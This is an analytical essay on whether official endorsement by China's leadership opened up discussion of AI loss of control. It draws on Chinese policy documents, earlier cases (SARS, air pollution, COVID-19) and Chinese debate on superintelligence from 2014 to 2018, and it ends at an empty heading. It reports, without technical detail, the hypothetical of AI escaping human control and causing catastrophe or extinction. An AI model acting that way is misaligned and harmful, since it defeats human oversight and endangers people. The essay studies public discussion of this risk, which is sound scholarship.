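# How official endorsement affected Chinese discussion of AI loss of control

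## How official statements shape what can be said in China

Loss of control (*shikong* in Chinese) means that an artificial intelligence (AI) system acts in ways that people can no longer correct or stop. Researchers in several countries, including China, see it as one way that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some include human extinction. Between 2018 and 2026, China's leaders went from asking in general terms for "controllable" AI to warning openly of AI's dangers, and a state standards committee described AI escaping human control. Chinese scientists, journalists and internet users discussed the same dangers before, during and after that change.

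It is hard to tell whether the official statements opened up this discussion. The Chinese Communist Party supervises the country's media, universities and internet platforms, so people may have begun to talk about loss of control once the leadership had shown that they could. The leaders may instead have taken up a subject that scientists had been raising for years, or their endorsement may mainly have made the subject more prominent and shown which versions of it were welcome. Timing is the first evidence to check, since a speech from 2023 cannot have caused an article from 2021. Evidence is also needed that the limits on discussion widened at all, because talk of AI danger may never have been forbidden.

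### From a leader's speech to a technical standard

A position of the leadership usually reaches the public several times over, in documents of different kinds. From the most authoritative to the most detailed, they are roughly these:

| Document | Who issues it | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi Jinping or another top leader | The highest. It sets a direction that officials will not openly contradict. |
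| News report of the speech | Xinhua, the state news agency | Often the fullest public version, so its wording becomes the official wording. |
| Party decision | The Central Committee, the Party's leading body between congresses | A programme for the whole Party and state. A subject may get a single clause. |
| Official explainer | Party offices, after the decision | A guide to the decision's meaning. It creates no duties. |
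| *People's Daily* commentary | The Central Committee's newspaper | A reading of the policy for a wide audience, sometimes more specific than the decision. |
| Ministry document | One ministry or several | Binding if it is a regulation, advisory if it is a set of norms. |
| Technical standard | An expert committee tied to a regulator | Often voluntary on paper, though regulators can make it a condition for releasing a product. |

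Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary, is at the top of this hierarchy, yet he seems to have left the detail of AI policy to others. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, found no sign that Xi had closely managed the AI rules the way he did COVID-19 policy (*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, 2023). In 2018 Xi said that AI must be "safe [or secure], reliable, and controllable", but he left officials to work out what would meet that goal.

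The public seldom gets the full text of a top leader's speech. Xi has twice addressed AI at a Politburo study session, a meeting where the Party's top leaders hear an expert and the general secretary then speaks. Both times the fullest account was a Xinhua report, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the second session, in 2025. The specialists interpreted the same few paragraphs quite differently. Scott Singer of Carnegie saw Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date, while Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little had changed since 2018. Official commentaries on Party decisions don't always have the same emphasis either. In July 2024, the Central Committee's Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) notes that an official explainer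 then brought up jobs and privacy, while a *People's Daily* op-ed discussed the safety of large AI models.

Further down, the two most important bodies are the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. The CAC is the main internet regulator and has drafted most of the binding rules on AI. It also has a Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Jiang (2026) uses in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*. TC260 works under the CAC's guidance. After the CAC and other agencies issued rules for generative AI in 2023, TC260 wrote the technical documents on how companies should comply (Singer and Sheehan, 2025, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*). TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, the text in which a state body describes loss of control.

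The signatures on a ministry document add to its weight. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatories on a major regulation as a partial measure of bureaucratic influence, which affects budgets and careers. Texts like the "Ethical Norms" of 2021 carry little weight. In that document, an expert committee of the science ministry asked that AI stay under human control. Sheehan classes it as soft law, issued by a single ministry and not necessarily representing the leadership's view.

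Vague official language can become more precise over time. Sheehan, in *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, gives the example of the duty to label AI-generated content, which first appeared in a 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms, went largely unenforced, and became a set of precise rules only in autumn 2025. On AI risk, official language is most explicit at the lower levels of authority, where it commits the leadership least. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, observed in the DigiChina forum that Xi named no technology and no scenario in 2025, while standards bodies and national security experts were increasingly referring to advanced risks, including existential ones. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, likewise found growing concern about loss of control in a standards roadmap.

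### How ideas reach the people who write the rules

Proposals can move up the ladder as well as down, according to Sheehan's 2023 account of how AI regulation gets made. Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. The first is a real-world change, such as a new technology. In the second, Xi's priorities and Party ideology define what kind of problem the change is. In the third, the "world of ideas", scholars, scientists, journalists and company lobbyists argue over what to do. In the fourth, the ministries and Party bodies turn some of those arguments into rules. Proposals move back and forth between the layers, and when Sheehan wrote, most of the work on AI had happened in the last two. The CAC acted as the hub. It got its issues in front of the Central Committee, wrote the drafts with help from outside experts, and then brought in other ministries as co-signatories.

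Sheehan gives examples of provisions that came about this way. Academics and journalists documented how algorithms put food-delivery workers in danger, and the regulation on recommendation algorithms later included protections for them. The technology company Tencent popularised the bland term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfakes", and regulators adopted it. In 2023 the CAC proposed requiring generative AI companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data, which would have been nearly impossible. Scholars published objections, companies such as Baidu lobbied quietly, and the final version was much softer.

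Ordinary people can also start this process. In June 2024, a Wuhan taxi company complained in a public letter that robotaxis were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and the dispute spread on social media. Several influential people in Chinese AI policy separately told Sheehan that this episode made officials take job losses from AI seriously. Sheehan finds it odd that a short online uproar had such a large effect, and had also heard about a drivers' strike, though no published source confirms it.

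In *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, the blogger logogram applies the funnel to loss of control, on the ground that not all policy comes from Xi. That seems reasonable. Sheehan described the debate over AI rules as unusually lively because the questions were technical and new and few interest groups had fixed positions, whereas the bounds of debate on a matter like Taiwan are extremely narrow. However, the worked examples concern online content and labour. They show that an idea can move from a scholar's article into a regulation, but not whether the idea of loss of control did so.

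### Three meanings of "permitted"

The question of whether China "allows" talk of AI catastrophe could mean any of three things. The least demanding meaning is that nobody deletes the text. The subject was plainly open in this sense when a Chinese science journal published *AI 时代的数智治理* ("Digital and intelligent governance in the AI era") (Chen, 2025), which discussed doomsday narratives about AI and the movement for "superalignment", meaning the control of AI more capable than people.

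State media coverage is a step beyond permission to speak, and much permitted speech never receives it. In September 2026 the state-run *Global Times* reported warnings by researchers at the American AI company Anthropic that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity. Guangming Online, another state outlet, ran the report, which Cowhig (2026) translated in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. At the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology showcase in Beijing, a leading AI scientist said publicly that China's AI sector had an unrealistic image of itself. China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, noticed that Xinhua's four reporters there wrote instead about robots doing backflips and serving coffee.

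The effect of speaking out on a person's career is the hardest of the three to observe, since a lecturer who decides to keep quiet leaves no trace. Some well-placed people clearly did not suffer. The computer scientist Gao Wen co-wrote a 2021 paper in which he and his colleagues expected AI that improves itself beyond human ability to cause catastrophe unless people took countermeasures. According to Sheehan, Gao was still serving on high-level government advisory bodies in 2024. But Gao had already lectured the Politburo on AI, and a junior academic could not assume the same protection.

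A web search found no order, leaked or published, against discussing AI extinction risk, but it did not systematically cover the archive of leaked orders that the website China Digital Times maintains. Such orders do exist on other subjects. China Digital Times (2023) published one, sent to universities and their research offices, that passed on a provincial propaganda department's ban on articles about the "pandemic-fighting spirit". The closest known case involving AI is from 2017, when the Google program AlphaGo played the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game go. Quartz reported a leaked instruction against live coverage in any form, including text commentary. One journalist told Quartz of a request not to mention Google at all, so the order probably had more to do with the company than with the program.

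The silence proves fairly little. Joe McDonald, covering the same match for the Associated Press, noted that censorship orders to Chinese media are officially secret. Many limits are also unwritten. China Digital Times, for example, describes an AI tool from *People's Daily* whose selling point is the newspaper's knowledge of what must not appear in print.

The CAC's open campaigns give somewhat better evidence, because the agency names its targets. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists disinformation, harm to minors, distorted literary classics and low-grade "digital swill". By September 2026 the CAC had counted more than 5.6 million deleted items and 49,000 penalised accounts, according to Xinhua's report on the campaign's second phase. The sample cases include accounts that stirred up panic with fake disaster footage, but none concerns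 an argument that AI might escape control. Broader categories could in principle cover such an argument. The campaign that Jiang reported in February 2026 targeted "malicious incitement of negative sentiments", and a notice translated by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, directed provincial offices to act against "malicious hyping" about companies.

Official disapproval of alarm about AI is on record. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes China rejecting American warnings that September as "fearmongering". In a commentary, the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* had already called for anxiety about AI's effect on jobs to be "controllable" too. Authors can learn from such remarks which tone to avoid, even when their work is well within what censors tolerate.

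### One word for safety and security

The official texts can also be ambiguous because the word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In Chinese policy it can mean keeping an AI system under control, protecting against hackers, or preserving the political security of the Party.

In December 2024 a group of Chinese technology companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on AI *anquan* and promised to test their models. Singer took it as a sign that Chinese developers, like their foreign counterparts, wanted safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project (2025) interpreted it as mostly a promise to keep chatbots politically obedient, based on standards that the CAC released three months later with input from ten of the signatories. Those standards require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions for chatbots and cover 31 risks, with violations of "core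 socialist values" listed first. The accompanying sample questions treat support for human rights as a possible threat to state power.

*Anquan* can mean either safety or security, so both readings are possible. China Media Project has the better evidence of what the word usually means when a Chinese regulator checks a product. That evidence doesn't settle what the companies meant in a separate pledge, which Singer and Sheehan found substantially similar to promises that firms from around the world had made in Seoul that May. A company can easily mean both. A rise in official mentions of *anquan* is therefore poor evidence, by itself, of greater official attention to loss of control. Passages on *shikong* (loss of control), or on keeping AI under human control, are better evidence, though even "controllable" has often meant Chinese control over the technology.

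### Four explanations and the order each predicts

If Chinese discussion of loss of control grew around the time of the official statements, the obvious explanation is cue-following, in which people take up a subject because they infer from a speech or document that it is safe or useful. In that case, discussion should be sparse or timid before the statements and rise soon afterwards, with writers borrowing the new official wording. The rise should be sharpest among people who depend on official favour.

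In anticipation, by contrast, scientists and journalists make the argument first, in their own terms, and the leadership adopts it later. They may have persuaded the leadership, as in Sheehan's funnel, or they may have made the argument earlier without influencing the leadership. Dates alone cannot show which happened. That requires evidence of contact, or an official text that repeats a distinctive phrase or proposal from the earlier debate.

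A third possibility is that the people who speak in public also draft the official texts, which would make the dates unreliable. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua University, chaired the committee behind the 2021 "Ethical Norms", and in 2023 co-wrote an international paper that warned of human extinction. When such a person gives an interview a month before a document appears, they seem to anticipate it, but a draft may already exist. The CAC standards of 2025 had been in preparation for over a year before they were released. If this explanation is right, public remarks and official texts should appear close together, in either order, and share names and phrases.

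Finally, an event outside China may have influenced officials and scientists at the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five days after Chinese regulators had finished their rules on deep synthesis. By April 2023 the CAC had published a new draft, and in June the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence devoted a full day of its conference to the safety of advanced AI. ChatGPT could have prompted both the draft and the conference program without either causing the other. If foreign events have this effect, Chinese discussion should jump when foreign discussion does, whatever the leadership has or has not said. Scientists should also usually respond first, because an article takes less time to produce than a regulation. Official statements made when little was happening abroad are therefore the best evidence of whether endorsement itself affects discussion.

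## Earlier cases: SARS, air pollution and COVID-19

China's leaders had changed their public position on a danger several times before they turned to AI. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, the smog of the early 2010s and the first weeks of COVID-19, people outside the leadership warned of the danger, officials later confirmed it, and for a while journalists could publish more than usual. These cases show how an official statement can affect public discussion in China, though the dangers differed from AI, which limits the comparison.

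### Who puts a danger on the agenda

In *Changing Models of China's Policy Agenda Setting* (2008), the political scientist Wang Shaoguang sorted the ways an issue reaches Chinese policymakers by who starts the process and how much the public participates.

| Model | Who starts it | Public's part | One of Wang's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed door | Leaders | Small | The price reform of 1988 |
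| Mobilization | Leaders | Large | The one-child policy of 1980 |
| Inside access | Official advisers | Small | A think tank's reports on farming in the early 1980s |
| Reach-out | Official advisers | Large | Advisers' public verdict in 2005 that medical reform had failed |
| Outside access | Citizens, usually prominent ones | Small | Letters opposing dams on the Nu River |
| Popular pressure | Citizens | Large | The end of the detention system for migrants in 2003 |

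Under mobilization, the leadership issues an instruction, perhaps as a *People's Daily* editorial, and officials then spread it, organise study of it and publicise model cases. The resulting discussion follows official cues almost by definition. Popular pressure runs from the public to the leadership, and Wang thought that by 2008 it had become common and mobilization largely obsolete. According to Wang, public criticism appeared three to five years before the policy changed in almost every policy area.

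Wang has no doubt that the criticism contributed to the changes, but concedes in the same article that researchers can usually only infer the link from the order of events. That order is weak evidence, since people rarely campaign for a policy that already exists. Wang was also writing when Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, was in power, and was arguing that "authoritarian" was the wrong word for Chinese politics.

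Pressure can build much faster after what Wang calls a focusing event, usually a disaster that does direct harm. In 2000 and 2001, Guangzhou newspapers ran at least six critical stories about the system for detaining migrants, and hardly anyone noticed. In March 2003, Sun Zhigang, a young man without the right identity document, died of a beating in a Guangzhou detention centre. A newspaper reported the death on 25 April, an uproar followed online, and the government abolished the system on 20 June.

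Maria Repnikova, who studies Chinese journalism at Georgia State University, said in Made in China Journal's interview *Media Politics in China* (2017) that the Party allows critical reporting because it informs the leadership about public grievances and local failures. This officially endorsed role for the press is called "media supervision". It has no legal protection and can end at any time. After the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, which killed more than 69,000 people, the authorities let journalists investigate for only a few weeks. When reporters showed that badly built schools had added to the death toll, the government rebuilt the schools and forbade further inquiry. Repnikova added that the grey zone in which such journalists work had shrunk under Xi.

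### SARS, 2003

Health workers in Guangdong province noticed an unusual pneumonia in December 2002, and by early January people there were panic-buying medicine. The newspapers that broke the story gave most of their coverage to official denials, according to *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*, a critical account by the US government's Congressional-Executive Commission on China.

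By spring the disease had reached Beijing. On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told a news conference that the capital had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a semi-retired surgeon at a leading military hospital, knew there were far more. He wrote to the state broadcaster CCTV and the Hong Kong-based broadcaster Phoenix. According to China Digital Times, neither responded, and the letter then leaked to *Time* magazine. On 9 April Jiang said publicly that he knew of at least 120 cases in three military hospitals. The same day, a vice-minister put the city's total at 22.

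In a 2023 essay carried by Michigan Public, Susan Jakes, the *Time* reporter who received the letter, credits Jiang with making it easier for other doctors and officials to tell the truth. The state media outlets Xinhua and the China News Service eventually named Jiang and acknowledged that he had forced the government to admit the truth, according to the South China Morning Post's *Doctor who exposed cover-up wins official recognition*.

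Political scientist Joseph Fewsmith's chronology in *China's Response to SARS* makes the cause less clear. China's cabinet discussed SARS on 2 April, and on 7 April, two days before Jiang spoke publicly, Premier Wen Jiabao reportedly complained that the military had failed to report its cases. Jiang certainly went public before the leadership did, but some leaders seem to have suspected the truth by then. Hu and Wen both said later that they had followed public opinion online during the outbreak, which Wang cites as evidence of the internet's growing influence.

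The change came on 20 April, when officials raised the number of cases from 37 to 339. Two days earlier, Zhang and the mayor of Beijing, Meng Xuenong, had become deputy heads of a new SARS task force. Neither appeared at the news conference where they were due to speak, and Xinhua soon announced in one-line reports that both had lost their Party posts (Los Angeles Times, *China Admits SARS Outbreak Far Worse, Fires 2 Key Officials*).

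Some newspapers then began to report openly on events other than SARS. Food poisoning made about 3,000 schoolchildren ill in the city of Haicheng. The story stayed out of the news at first, but reporters soon brought it to a national audience, and one article demanded the public's right to know. State media also disclosed that 70 sailors had died in a submarine. Military analysts could not recall China openly reporting such a disaster before.

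Five days later, on 25 April, the propaganda authorities began telling the media to present the epidemic as a test of the national spirit. Fewsmith observed that this let the leadership be franker about the disease while implying that any outlet that strayed from the line was unpatriotic. The US commission lists several actions against outlets that did. In April two Xinhua editors lost their jobs for publishing a document about SARS, and the authorities replaced the editor of *Southern Weekend*, a newspaper known for sensitive reporting. In June they blocked an issue of the magazine *Caijing*, and in July the Propaganda Department told at least one television station not to invite academics to discuss the government's response. Newspapers could criticise local officials, but not the central government or the censorship that had helped the disease to spread.

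Official recognition did not protect Jiang for long. In 2004 he asked the premier to reassess the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and later spent eight months under house arrest for denouncing it. Mainland media did not report his death in 2023, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Doctor who exposed China's 2003 SARS cover-up dies at 91* (2023).

### Air pollution, 2011–2015

The argument over smog developed more slowly. It began in 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing started posting hourly readings of PM2.5, particles fine enough to get deep into the lungs. The city's published figures covered only larger particles and often made the air look much better. In late 2011 the property developer Pan Shiyi asked his followers on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, whether the country should adopt a PM2.5 standard. Tens of thousands voted, most of them in favour.

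Beijing began publishing PM2.5 readings in January 2012, and the central government added PM2.5 to the national air standard soon afterwards. In 2013 it began building a nationwide system of monitors with live public data. Premier Li Keqiang declared "war on pollution" in March 2014, at the annual session of China's legislature. The strongest official language therefore came more than two years after the online campaign, when the government had already met the campaign's main demand.

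The official figures gave people new information as well as permission to talk. Barwick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *From Fog to Smog*, found that the monitoring programme led people to avoid outdoor pollution and spend more on protective products. They conservatively estimated that its health benefits were about ten times its costs. When discussion grows after an official statement, some of the growth may likewise come from the information in the statement.

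By 2015 concern about pollution was official policy, but that didn't protect the most popular expression of that concern. On 28 February Chai Jing, a former CCTV journalist, released *Under the Dome*, a self-funded documentary about the smog. It passed 100 million views within days. Wong (2015) reported in the *New York Times* that China's new environment minister, Chen Jining, compared it to *Silent Spring*, the 1962 book that energised the American environmental movement.

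The censors seem to have acted from the start. A leaked directive dated 28 February, published by China Digital Times, told the media to stop promoting the film. A notice of 3 March, translated in China Digital Times' *Minitrue* (2015), passed on an order from the Party's Central Propaganda Department to end all coverage, so that nothing would distract from that year's legislative session. It also called for the deletion of posts that used the film to attack the government. Another directive, dated 6 March, ordered video sites to remove the film. Leaked orders can be inexact in their wording and dates, but Nectar Gan of the *South China Morning Post* reported on 6 March that the film had disappeared from the main video sites and from the portal of *People's Daily*.

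Weibo users could still discuss the film, and many complained about its removal, according to Gulf Times' *China blocks video on smog after it goes viral*. People could also still discuss pollution. The film stood out partly because it drew an enormous audience just before a political meeting, and partly because of whom it blamed. The filmmaker Hao Wu, quoted in Bloomberg's *China Hails, Then Bans a Documentary* (2015), said that Chai had "really pointed fingers" at the government for weak enforcement. Either the timing and size of the audience or the criticism could explain the ban. The minister's praise also shows that an official cue can be misleading, because one part of the state was recommending the film while another was suppressing it.

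### COVID-19, 2019–2020

On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat group about a patient whose test result pointed to SARS. The city's health authorities announced a cluster of pneumonia cases the next day. In early January police reprimanded Li for the message. The government did not acknowledge that the new virus was spreading between people until 20 January, and the lockdown of Wuhan began three days later.

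Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and elsewhere measured how much Weibo users discussed the outbreak before and after that announcement (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2020, *Limited Early Warnings and Public Attention to Coronavirus Disease 2019 in China*). They used 52,268 accounts selected at random in 2015, so the sample did not favour people interested in disease. For each day from 31 December to 12 February, they calculated the share of posts that matched a fixed list of keywords.

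Very few of the 1,101 matching posts were from before 20 January. Their share of the day's posts then rose quickly, reaching 8–9% at the start of the lockdown and peaking at 11% on 6–7 February, when Li died of the virus.

Other studies of Weibo mostly agree on the jump in posts, but they also found discussion before it. *Characterizing Weibo Social Media Posts From Wuhan, China During the Early Stages* counted 10,159 posts about the outbreak from Wuhan alone between 31 December and 20 January, more than a quarter of them on the last day. About 41% of the posts contained only government information or news, so much of the early discussion repeated what officials or the press had already published. *Public Engagement and Government Responsiveness in the Communications About COVID-19* dates the start of the steep rise to 18 January, two days before the announcement, as confirmed cases were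 climbing.

The Weibo figures are consistent with people following official cues, but they don't establish that official permission caused the increase in posts. On 20 January people also learned that they were in danger, and those who hadn't known had little reason to post about it earlier. Censorship could also have lowered the earlier numbers. Zhu and colleagues detected only eight posts that censors had removed after publication, but their method missed anything that Weibo blocked beforehand. The highest peak followed the death of a man whom the police had punished for speaking, rather than an official cue.

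Journalists also became bolder after 20 January. Caixin, a business news group, assigned three dozen reporters to a four-part investigation that began with the cover-up in Wuhan. Repnikova (2020), in *The Subtle Muckrakers of the Coronavirus Epidemic*, explains how such reporting was possible. Local officials supervise only the media registered in their own province, and most of the in-depth reports came from outlets based elsewhere. Writers also expressed their criticism through experts, or left it implicit in stories about suffering doctors and patients. Repnikova expected the authorities to step in once blame moved from local to central government. Global Voices' *China censors report of how authorities hid COVID-19 genome sequence test result* (2020) suggests that the rising case numbers and the sudden lockdown also helped some journalists overcome their fear of punishment.

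Censors kept deleting articles throughout this supposed window of openness. A group of journalism graduates who published as Young Weekly looked at popular news accounts and counted 41 deleted reports from 18 outlets, the first published on 23 January and the last on 13 March. Many were interviews with doctors. One profile of a whistleblower disappeared within hours, and readers reposted it in foreign languages and Morse code. Young Weekly's own article also disappeared within hours, but it survives in translation as The China Project's *All the early COVID-19 stories censored off Chinese internet*. Young Weekly did not say how many articles the outlets published in total, so its count does not give a deletion rate. Despite the censorship, Chinese media apparently produced more high-quality investigations in those few months than in the previous several years, according to *9 Lessons from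 Chinese Journalists on Covering COVID-19* from GIJN, an international network of investigative reporters.

### How well the pattern fits AI

In all three cases, people who had seen the danger firsthand spoke about it before the leadership did. Discussion grew after the leadership confirmed the danger, and soon turned to who was responsible. Censors then acted against criticism that spread too widely or targeted officials who were too senior, but people could still discuss the subject. If AI followed the same course, scientists would warn of loss of control first, an official statement would then prompt a surge of wider discussion, and new restrictions would follow, perhaps within days.

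Discussion of AI loss of control probably followed a different pattern. When the Politburo held its first study session on AI, in 2018, no AI system had escaped human control and hurt anyone. Loss of control had no focusing event, and no death like Sun Zhigang's or Li Wenliang's had made the public angry at officials. AI's more ordinary harms fit the earlier cases better, since delivery riders and taxi drivers had real grievances that reached policymakers.

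For loss of control, inside access seems the more likely route. Between December 2002 and April 2007 the Politburo held 41 sessions with invited scholars, which Wang took as a sign that advisers were gaining influence. Gao Wen's lecture to the Politburo on AI continued this practice. According to Wang, though, advisers normally go public only as a last resort, when they meet strong opposition inside the system. Yet Gao and Xue Lan, who both advised the state, put their names to published warnings about AI catastrophe. Perhaps they risked less than Jiang had, because no ministry was defending a false figure.

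The most important difference between the two epidemics and AI loss of control is probably concealment. In 2003 and 2020 officials had been hiding facts, and their admissions made public what doctors already knew but could not safely publish. No one was hiding a comparable AI incident, and an official warning about loss of control told Chinese readers little that they could not already find in a journal or in foreign news. A statement about AI should therefore have had a much smaller effect than the announcement of 20 January 2020.

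AI also differs from the earlier cases in who would be blamed. The central leadership could tolerate reporting on SARS and COVID-19 partly because city and provincial officials took most of the criticism. No province was responsible for the risk of losing control of AI, and the companies building it had Beijing's encouragement, so criticising the pace of development would come close to criticising national policy. Foreign companies were a safer subject because they had no power over Chinese reporters, just as Wuhan officials had none over a Beijing newspaper. State media's coverage of the warnings from Anthropic's researchers in 2026 would fit this explanation, though one example is weak evidence.

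AI also had no public number, like a case count or a PM2.5 reading, that showed whether it was "controllable". Jiang could compare his 120 patients with the ministry's 22, and anyone in Beijing could compare the embassy's PM2.5 reading with the city's. Without such a figure for AI, nobody could show that an official was wrong, and newspapers had no daily number to keep the story going.

Of the three cases, air pollution is the closest to AI. It was a slow, technical problem that foreign information helped to bring to public attention, and the leadership made its strongest statements late. Counting mentions alone can mislead, because coverage of pollution could have kept growing in 2015 even as the authorities suppressed *Under the Dome*, the best-known criticism of their record. For AI, more articles on *shikong* after a speech by Xi would be modest evidence that the limits on discussion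 had widened. The evidence would be stronger if writers could also say who was at fault, or argue for a policy that the leadership had not already adopted.

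## Chinese discussion of superintelligence, 2014–2022

Superintelligence is AI that surpasses people in every kind of thinking. In June 2014, more than four years before the Politburo's first study session on AI, a Chinese state newspaper discussed whether such machines might take over. *Science and Technology Daily*'s *机器人“进化”卡在哪？* (2014) ("Where is robot 'evolution' stuck?") reported the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning on American television that AI could become a real danger in the not too distant future. The article added that people were developing AI while worrying that it would one day become "master of the world".

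### Urban's essay, AlphaGo and Hawking's speech

The idea reached a much larger audience in early 2015. That January, the American blogger Tim Urban published a long illustrated essay on the road to superintelligence. It drew on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake people around 2045, and on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats AI as a possible cause of human extinction. A translator using the pen name Xie Xiongmao Jun (roughly "Mr Panda Xie") posted a Chinese version on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. According to William Wang's *奇点理论* ("Singularity theory", 2015), the translation spread widely in February on WeChat, China's main messaging app, under the title "AI reaches the singularity: the strongest argument, in three parts".

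Wang gave no reader numbers and, as a critic of the essay, had some reason to exaggerate its popularity. But people were still reading it a year later. After a computer beat a champion at Go, a user of a Chinese technology forum shared the translation again and said it was terrifying every time they read it. In 2015, the state-owned publisher CITIC Press also released a Chinese edition of Bostrom's book.

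Some Chinese scholars were already using the word *shikong* for this danger. In 2015 Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, said that if people lost control of AI, it would happen once AI reached human level. Jiang said the loss of control would be complete by the time AI became superintelligent.

Google's AlphaGo beat the South Korean go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. In China, some people asked whether robots might one day conquer humanity. Others told them not to panic, arguing that go was a kind of calculation, so a computer was bound to win sooner or later. One commentator had given the same advice in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

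In July 2017 people were still arguing about superintelligence at a public roundtable, which the Shanghai newspaper *Wen Hui Bao* (2017) printed. An engineer asked about a lecture in Beijing by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had predicted that inorganic beings would replace organic humans. Yu Hai, one of the speakers, answered that the prediction made sense only if such beings were conscious, and that Harari himself had said machines had intelligence without consciousness. Yu also trusted future humans not to let their own AI destroy them. The argument about consciousness is weaker than it sounds, because a machine could in principle do great harm by competently pursuing its goals, whether or not it felt anything.

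Hawking addressed China's technology industry in April 2017, in a video speech to the GMIC conference in Beijing. He named the "potential loss of control of AI systems" as the main long-term concern, and the Chinese version used *shikong* for "loss of control". He also said that "perhaps we should all stop for a moment" and direct research towards social benefit. In the Chinese version, he suggested pausing scientific research itself. The science outlet Zhishifenzi published the full text in both languages in *霍金最新演讲* (2017) ("Hawking's latest speech") and on its Caixin blog. Chinese readers could therefore read Hawking's call to pause AI research six years before the pause letter of 2023.

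Hawking answered eight questions from Chinese entrepreneurs, a physicist, Weibo users and the host, none of whom asked how to keep AI under control. The investor Kai-Fu Lee said that restraining people was harder than restraining AI, and asked what to do about the big internet companies. Zhang Yaqin, then president of Baidu, asked what would follow data-driven computation as a way of understanding the universe. Sheehan reports that Zhang was among the senior figures who spoke publicly about AI safety in 2023. The musician and investor Hu Haiquan asked about human extinction, but Hawking did not include AI in his list of causes, which ranged from overpopulation to lack of water. The organisers presumably chose the questions, so the questions are a poor measure of what the public wanted to know.

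By late 2017 the subject was common enough on WeChat to annoy specialists. One AI researcher complained that friends and relatives kept forwarding sensational headlines, and that the media kept citing predictions of the end of humanity by a black-hole physicist with no background in AI.

### Should anyone worry about strong AI, or build it?

Chinese researchers of this period usually wrote about "strong AI" (*qiang rengong zhineng*), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every area. The term overlaps with what English-speaking researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI).

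Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, was among the first to discuss superintelligence in the general press. On 7 January 2015, weeks before Urban's essay appeared in Chinese, he asked in *China Reading Weekly*, a newspaper about books, whether humans could build a "superbrain". According to logogram's summary of the article, Huang saw no fundamental barrier to copying the human brain's functions in a physical device or in simulation. He argued that machine components were already better than biological ones in some respects, and that a machine brain could work without rest, cooperate at any scale and improve itself repeatedly. He thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them.

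The article was mostly optimistic. Huang hoped that a superbrain would be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people and that humanity might merge into its evolution. He admitted that this might be too optimistic, and that whether people would meet angels or devils "remains to be seen". A Chinese scientist could evidently discuss the replacement of humanity in a newspaper in 2015, even cheerfully.

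William Wang, then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, replied to the popular excitement that June in the magazine of the China Computer Federation, the country's main professional body for computer scientists. Wang called Kurzweil's theory junk science because it had no mathematical statement, measurable test or repeatable experiment. Wang also pointed out that Kurzweil sold expensive longevity supplements to people who hoped to live until the singularity. Wang wrote that there was "absolutely no need" for people to fear for their safety, noting that speech recognition failed on strong accents, translation from Chinese was poor, and deep learning had made no breakthrough in reasoning or planning. The article closed with a joke from the computer scientist Justine Cassell that frightened people need only wait 20 minutes for the robots' batteries to run out.

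Much of this was fair criticism of Kurzweil, but it mostly did not address Bostrom's argument. A person can think that the singularity is badly defined and its date invented, and still expect a much more capable machine to be hard to control. The evidence from AI's failures in 2015 also soon became outdated, because AI has since overcome most of them.

In January 2018, Zhou Zhihua, a prominent machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, objected in the same magazine that recent progress had all been in "weak" AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and that mainstream researchers were not aiming at strong AI. Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues summarise Zhou as advising against strong AI research out of concern about where it might lead (*针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略*, "Technical countermeasures for the security risks of strong AI", 2021). Huang answered a month later that humanity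 couldn't confine itself to weak AI, that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence, and that science still had to explain consciousness.

Zhou and Huang disagreed mainly about whether to build strong AI, and both took its possibility seriously enough to argue over it, so Zhou was not simply a sceptic. Zhou's position was more restrictive, since it would have closed off a field of research that the state could have chosen to fund. Few people outside the profession would have read the exchange.

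Marxist philosophers had their own reason for thinking the worry misplaced. Yuan Wei, in *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* ("AI: to rule humans or to serve them?"), argued from historical materialism that both the benefits and the risks of AI come from its use, which depends on a society's mode of production. On this view, who owns an AI system matters more than what goals the system might have. The argument fits official ideology, but it does not address a system that acts against its owner's wishes.

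### Warnings from state institutions, 2018–2021

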